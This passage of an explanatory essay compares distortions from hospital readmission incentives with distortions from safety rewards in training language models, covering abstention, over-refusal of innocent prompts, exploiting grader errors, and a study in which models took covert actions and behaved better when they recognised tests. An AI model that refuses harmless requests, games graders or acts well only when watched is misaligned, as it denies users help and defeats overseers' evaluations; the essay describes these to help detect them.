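The result from Lebanon is somewhat clearer. In early 2018 its health ministry told about 140 hospitals that their payment would depend partly on readmissions after stroke, pneumonia, gallbladder removal and hospital stays in general. *Impact of pay-for-performance on hospital readmissions in Lebanon* (Khalife, Ammar and colleagues, 2024) compared the next 19 months with the trend since 2011. Readmissions fell by 13.6% after stroke and 5.9% after gallbladder removal, relative to their earlier levels. The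 study found no change for pneumonia or for stays in general.

The study also found no change after heart attacks, cataract surgery or appendix removal, which the scheme did not measure separately. A general improvement in hospital care is therefore less likely to explain the two falls. But the result is modest, because only two of the four paid measures improved and the margin of error for gallbladder removal ran from almost nothing to 11.8%. The ministry had included hospital stays in general so that hospitals wouldn't improve the targeted conditions at the expense of the rest.

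A developer can make a better comparison than any of these by doing two training runs that differ only in whether they include the safety reward. It can also add a third run with uninformative rewards, like the lottery described earlier. Comparing this year's product with last year's gives much weaker evidence, because the company will usually have changed the model, its instructions and its filters as well.

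### Coverage and the cost of an error

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. After training, it answers 60 of them and gets 54 right. Accuracy on answered questions has risen from 70% to 90%, while coverage has fallen from 100% to 60%. Users now get 54 right answers instead of 70, and 6 wrong ones instead of 30.

Whether this is an improvement depends on the cost of an error. With the same scoring as before (1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for a wrong one), the totals are:

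| Cost of a wrong answer (L) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 54 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 51 |
| 1 | 40 | 48 |
| 5 | −80 | 24 |

The two scores are equal when 70 − 30L = 54 − 6L, which gives L = 2/3. If the penalty for each error is larger than that, the trained model scores higher. Abstentions may also deserve a penalty, because the user has to look elsewhere. If we deduct 0.2 points for each one, the trained model's score falls by 8 points and the break-even value of L rises to 1.

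Mohamadi and colleagues saw the same reversal when they scored their puzzle-solving models with several different deductions for errors. The model trained without a penalty averaged 0.84 per puzzle when errors lost no points, but −2.36 when each error lost 20. At that higher deduction, the model trained with a penalty of 10 averaged 0.56. No model did best at every deduction, so a developer who reports only one score has decided for the user how heavily errors count.

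Total coverage also does not show which questions the model has stopped answering. In the next table, half of the 100 questions are easy and half are hard. Both trained models answer 60 questions, 54 of them correctly.

| | Starting model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions answered | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Easy questions right | 45 | 46 | 29 |
| Hard questions answered | 50 | 10 | 30 |
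| Hard questions right | 25 | 8 | 25 |

Model A now abstains on most of the hard questions, including many that the starting model got right. Model B gets as many hard questions right as the starting model did but abstains unnecessarily on easy ones. The developer might improve B by rewarding abstention less on easy questions, while A may need more training on hard ones.

The developer should decide which questions are hard before training. A developer who decides afterwards may call a question hard because the model declined it, which would make nearly every abstention look sensible. One way to measure difficulty is to have the starting model attempt each question several times. A few questions will look hard only because those attempts were unlucky, and they will seem to get easier later whatever the training does, so the control run has to be tested on the same questions. Mohamadi and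 colleagues instead sorted their puzzles by logical complexity, which doesn't depend on any model's results.

Refusals need a different check, because declining a harmful request is often right. The developer can write pairs of prompts that look alike but differ in purpose. One could be the worried parent's question about paracetamol from earlier, and the other a question about how much to put in a toddler's drink. Suppose a model refuses 70 of 100 harmful prompts and 10 of the 100 innocent prompts paired with them. After training, it refuses 95 of the harmful prompts and 35 of the innocent ones. The harm score has improved, but the gap between the two refusal rates is still 60 points. The model has become more reluctant without getting clearly better at telling the prompts apart. That may still be worthwhile for a subject in which one harmful answer could kill many people.

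### Deaths after discharge

A hospital can lower its readmission rate by looking after patients better or by not readmitting patients who need it. Deaths are a useful held-out measure because they don't affect the readmission penalties and should help to distinguish the two. Medicare also gave hospitals incentives to reduce deaths, but these were much smaller than the readmission penalties.

*Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues, 2018) covers 8.3 million hospitalisations from April 2005 to March 2015. It divides the ten years into four equal periods: two before the scheme was announced, one between the announcement and the first penalties, and one after penalties began. The table shows the change from each period to the next, in percentage points, in the share of patients who died within 30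 days of discharge.

| Change | Heart failure | Pneumonia | Heart attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the two periods before the announcement | +0.27 | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| After the announcement | +0.49 | +0.26 | −0.08 |
| After penalties began | +0.52 | +0.44 | +0.15 |

Deaths after heart failure were already rising, but the rise sped up by 0.22 points and then by 0.25. For pneumonia, the figures were 0.22 and 0.40. NATAP's *CMS Incentivizes Bad Health Care* (2018) quotes Changyu Shen, one of the researchers, as saying that if the scheme was responsible, it may have led to 10,000 additional deaths in five years.

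Most of the increase came from patients who died without being readmitted to hospital. We would expect this if hospitals were turning away patients who needed admission, but also if more patients were choosing to die at home. The pattern was similar when Wadhera and colleagues left out patients in hospice care, which makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After Hospitalization*, reached the opposite conclusion from much of the same Medicare data. They plotted monthly death rates from 2006 to 2014 and tested whether the slope changed in April 2010, just after the program was announced, or in October 2012, when the penalties began. The death rate after heart failure rose by 0.004 percentage points a month before the announcement, 0.010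 between the announcement and the penalties, and 0.006 afterwards. Chance could explain both changes in slope. For pneumonia, the slope went from 0.005 to −0.001 and then to 0.004, and chance could explain these changes too. In another analysis, the rise in deaths after heart failure began as early as 2007.

The two studies conflict less over heart failure than their conclusions suggest. Within Khera's margin of error, the slope could have increased by as much as 0.015 points a month at the announcement. Averaged over the 30 months before the penalties, that would have added about 0.22 points, which is what Wadhera and colleagues found. For pneumonia, the average increase could have been at most about 0.03 points within the same margin, so the studies disagree there.

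The results in *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* (Huckfeldt, Escarce and colleagues, 2019) fall between the two. The study found that deaths rose among white patients with heart failure and that the trends for pneumonia were stable.

Counting deaths only after discharge can also mislead, because a patient who goes home sooner may die at home instead of in hospital. Between 2006 and 2014, deaths within 30 days of discharge after heart failure rose from 7.4% to 9.2%, while deaths in hospital fell from 4.3% to 3.5%. When Khera and colleagues counted both, the rate rose only from 12.7% to 13.6%. For pneumonia, the combined rate stayed at about 13.2%. Wadhera and colleagues found no significant increase in deaths within 45 days of admission once penalties began.

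MedPAC also counted deaths in hospital and after discharge together. Risk-adjusted deaths fell for all three conditions between 2010 and 2016, and hospitals that reduced readmissions more also tended to reduce deaths slightly more. MedPAC found "no compelling evidence" that the scheme had increased deaths. But this correlation can't rule out harm, because good hospitals may improve on both measures while the scheme harms patients at other hospitals.

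Heart failure admissions per head fell by 14% over the same years, probably because doctors treated milder cases outside hospital. The patients still admitted would then have been sicker, and a higher proportion of them would have died even if their care was as good as before. Risk adjustment corrects for this only as far as the records show how ill patients were. A study that followed everyone with heart failure, admitted or not, would have avoided the problem. The best study of heart surgery report cards did this by following everyone with a heart attack. Harm to heart failure patients is possible and harm to pneumonia patients is less likely, but nobody has established either.

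A hospital's readmission rate can fall because more patients die, just as a model's error rate can fall because it abstains more often. One remedy is to count death and readmission as the same failure. *Impact on hospital ranking of basing readmission measures on a composite endpoint* tested this on 344,565 admissions to 204 hospitals. About 10.9% of patients died in hospital or were readmitted within seven days, while 6.75% of those discharged alive were readmitted in that time. Hospitals differed more on the combined measure than on readmission alone. If Medicare paid hospitals based on the combined measure, however, evaluators would need a different one to check whether safety had improved.

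For a language model, the held-out measure should likewise cover the harm the reward might cause. If the reward penalises false statements, for example, the developer could have specialists count how many correct and useful answers each model gives to the same questions. The people choosing training settings should not see these results while they work.

### Looking again when the reward changes

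Early results can exaggerate a reward's lasting effect. Khera and colleagues found that heart failure readmissions fell by 0.085 points a month between the announcement of penalties and the first penalties, but by only 0.022 points a month afterwards. An evaluator who extrapolated the earlier trend in 2012 would have predicted almost four times the improvement that followed.

Changes to the scheme gave researchers further tests. The maximum penalty rose from 1% of a hospital's basic Medicare payments in 2012 to 3% in 2014, when the scheme also began to cover chronic lung disease. If penalties drive observation stays, each change should affect them soon after it begins, so Wright and colleagues analysed lung disease separately. Other changes made the years harder to compare. In October 2015, for example, Medicare widened its definition of pneumonia to include some patients with sepsis, which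 more than doubled the number of cases. An evaluator has to apply one definition to all the years or treat the later figures as a new series.

After a bonus ends, an evaluator should check for crowding out by comparing how much of the rewarded work people do with how much they did before the bonus began. With a model, the main risk is later training, because a round of training in coding or conversation may weaken the model's caution or spread that caution to new subjects. The developer should therefore repeat the original tests after each round and add new prompts in case the model has learned the old ones.

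### Models that recognise tests

All of these checks assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of cases when it believes the situation is real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20% of the tests before training, the developer measures a misbehaviour rate of 4%. If it recognises 80% of them after training, the measured rate falls to 1%, although its behaviour in real use hasn't changed.

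In a 2025 study, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to consider rules against deception before acting. Across a varied set of tests, the rate of covert actions, such as secretly withholding relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the trained models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. A model took fewer covert actions when the researchers altered its reasoning to make it more aware of being tested, and more when they made it less aware. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from recognising tests, though the study doesn't establish how much.

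Later models have the same problem. Anthropic reported in its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model recognised many alignment tests and generally behaved unusually well when it did. Apollo Research saw so much test awareness in early testing of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, according to Anthropic's February 2026 system card for that model.

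More realistic tests make it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested. A developer can use requests from real users, as OpenAI did for safe-completions, or remove whatever cues a model mentions and run the test again. It can also compare the model's behaviour when its reasoning mentions a test and when it doesn't, but a model may recognise a test without writing so. A control run protects less against this problem than against others, because the safety reward itself may teach the model to recognise tests. The developer should therefore measure recognition before and after training, and trust a better safety score less if recognition has also risen.

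### Signs of distortion

The table lists a warning sign for each distortion and a comparison that would help to confirm it.

| Distortion | Sign | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect of unscored work | Scored results improve while unscored ones fall below their earlier trend | The same unscored results in a group or training run without the reward |
| Case selection | Coverage falls most among hard cases | Outcomes for everyone at risk, grouped by difficulty measured beforehand |
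| Over-refusal | Refusals of innocent prompts rise along with refusals of harmful ones | Matched pairs of prompts, before and after training |
| Too much abstention | Accuracy on answered questions rises while the number of right answers falls | Total value of both models' answers at several costs of an error |
| Crowding at a cut-off | Results pile up just on the passing side | Results far from the cut-off, with and without the reward |
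| Relabelling | Counted events fall while similar uncounted events rise | Both kinds of event together, in rewarded and unrewarded groups |
| False records | Records improve but outcomes that are hard to hide do not | Independent records, or a repeat of the check that the record describes |
| Exploiting a grader's errors | The training score rises while a held-out measure stalls or falls | Specialists' judgements of old and new answers, without knowing which is which |
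| Recognising tests | Good behaviour goes with remarks about being tested | The same tasks without the cues, or requests from real use |
| Loss of the original motive | Work falls below its earlier level after payment stops | Similar staff who never received the payment |
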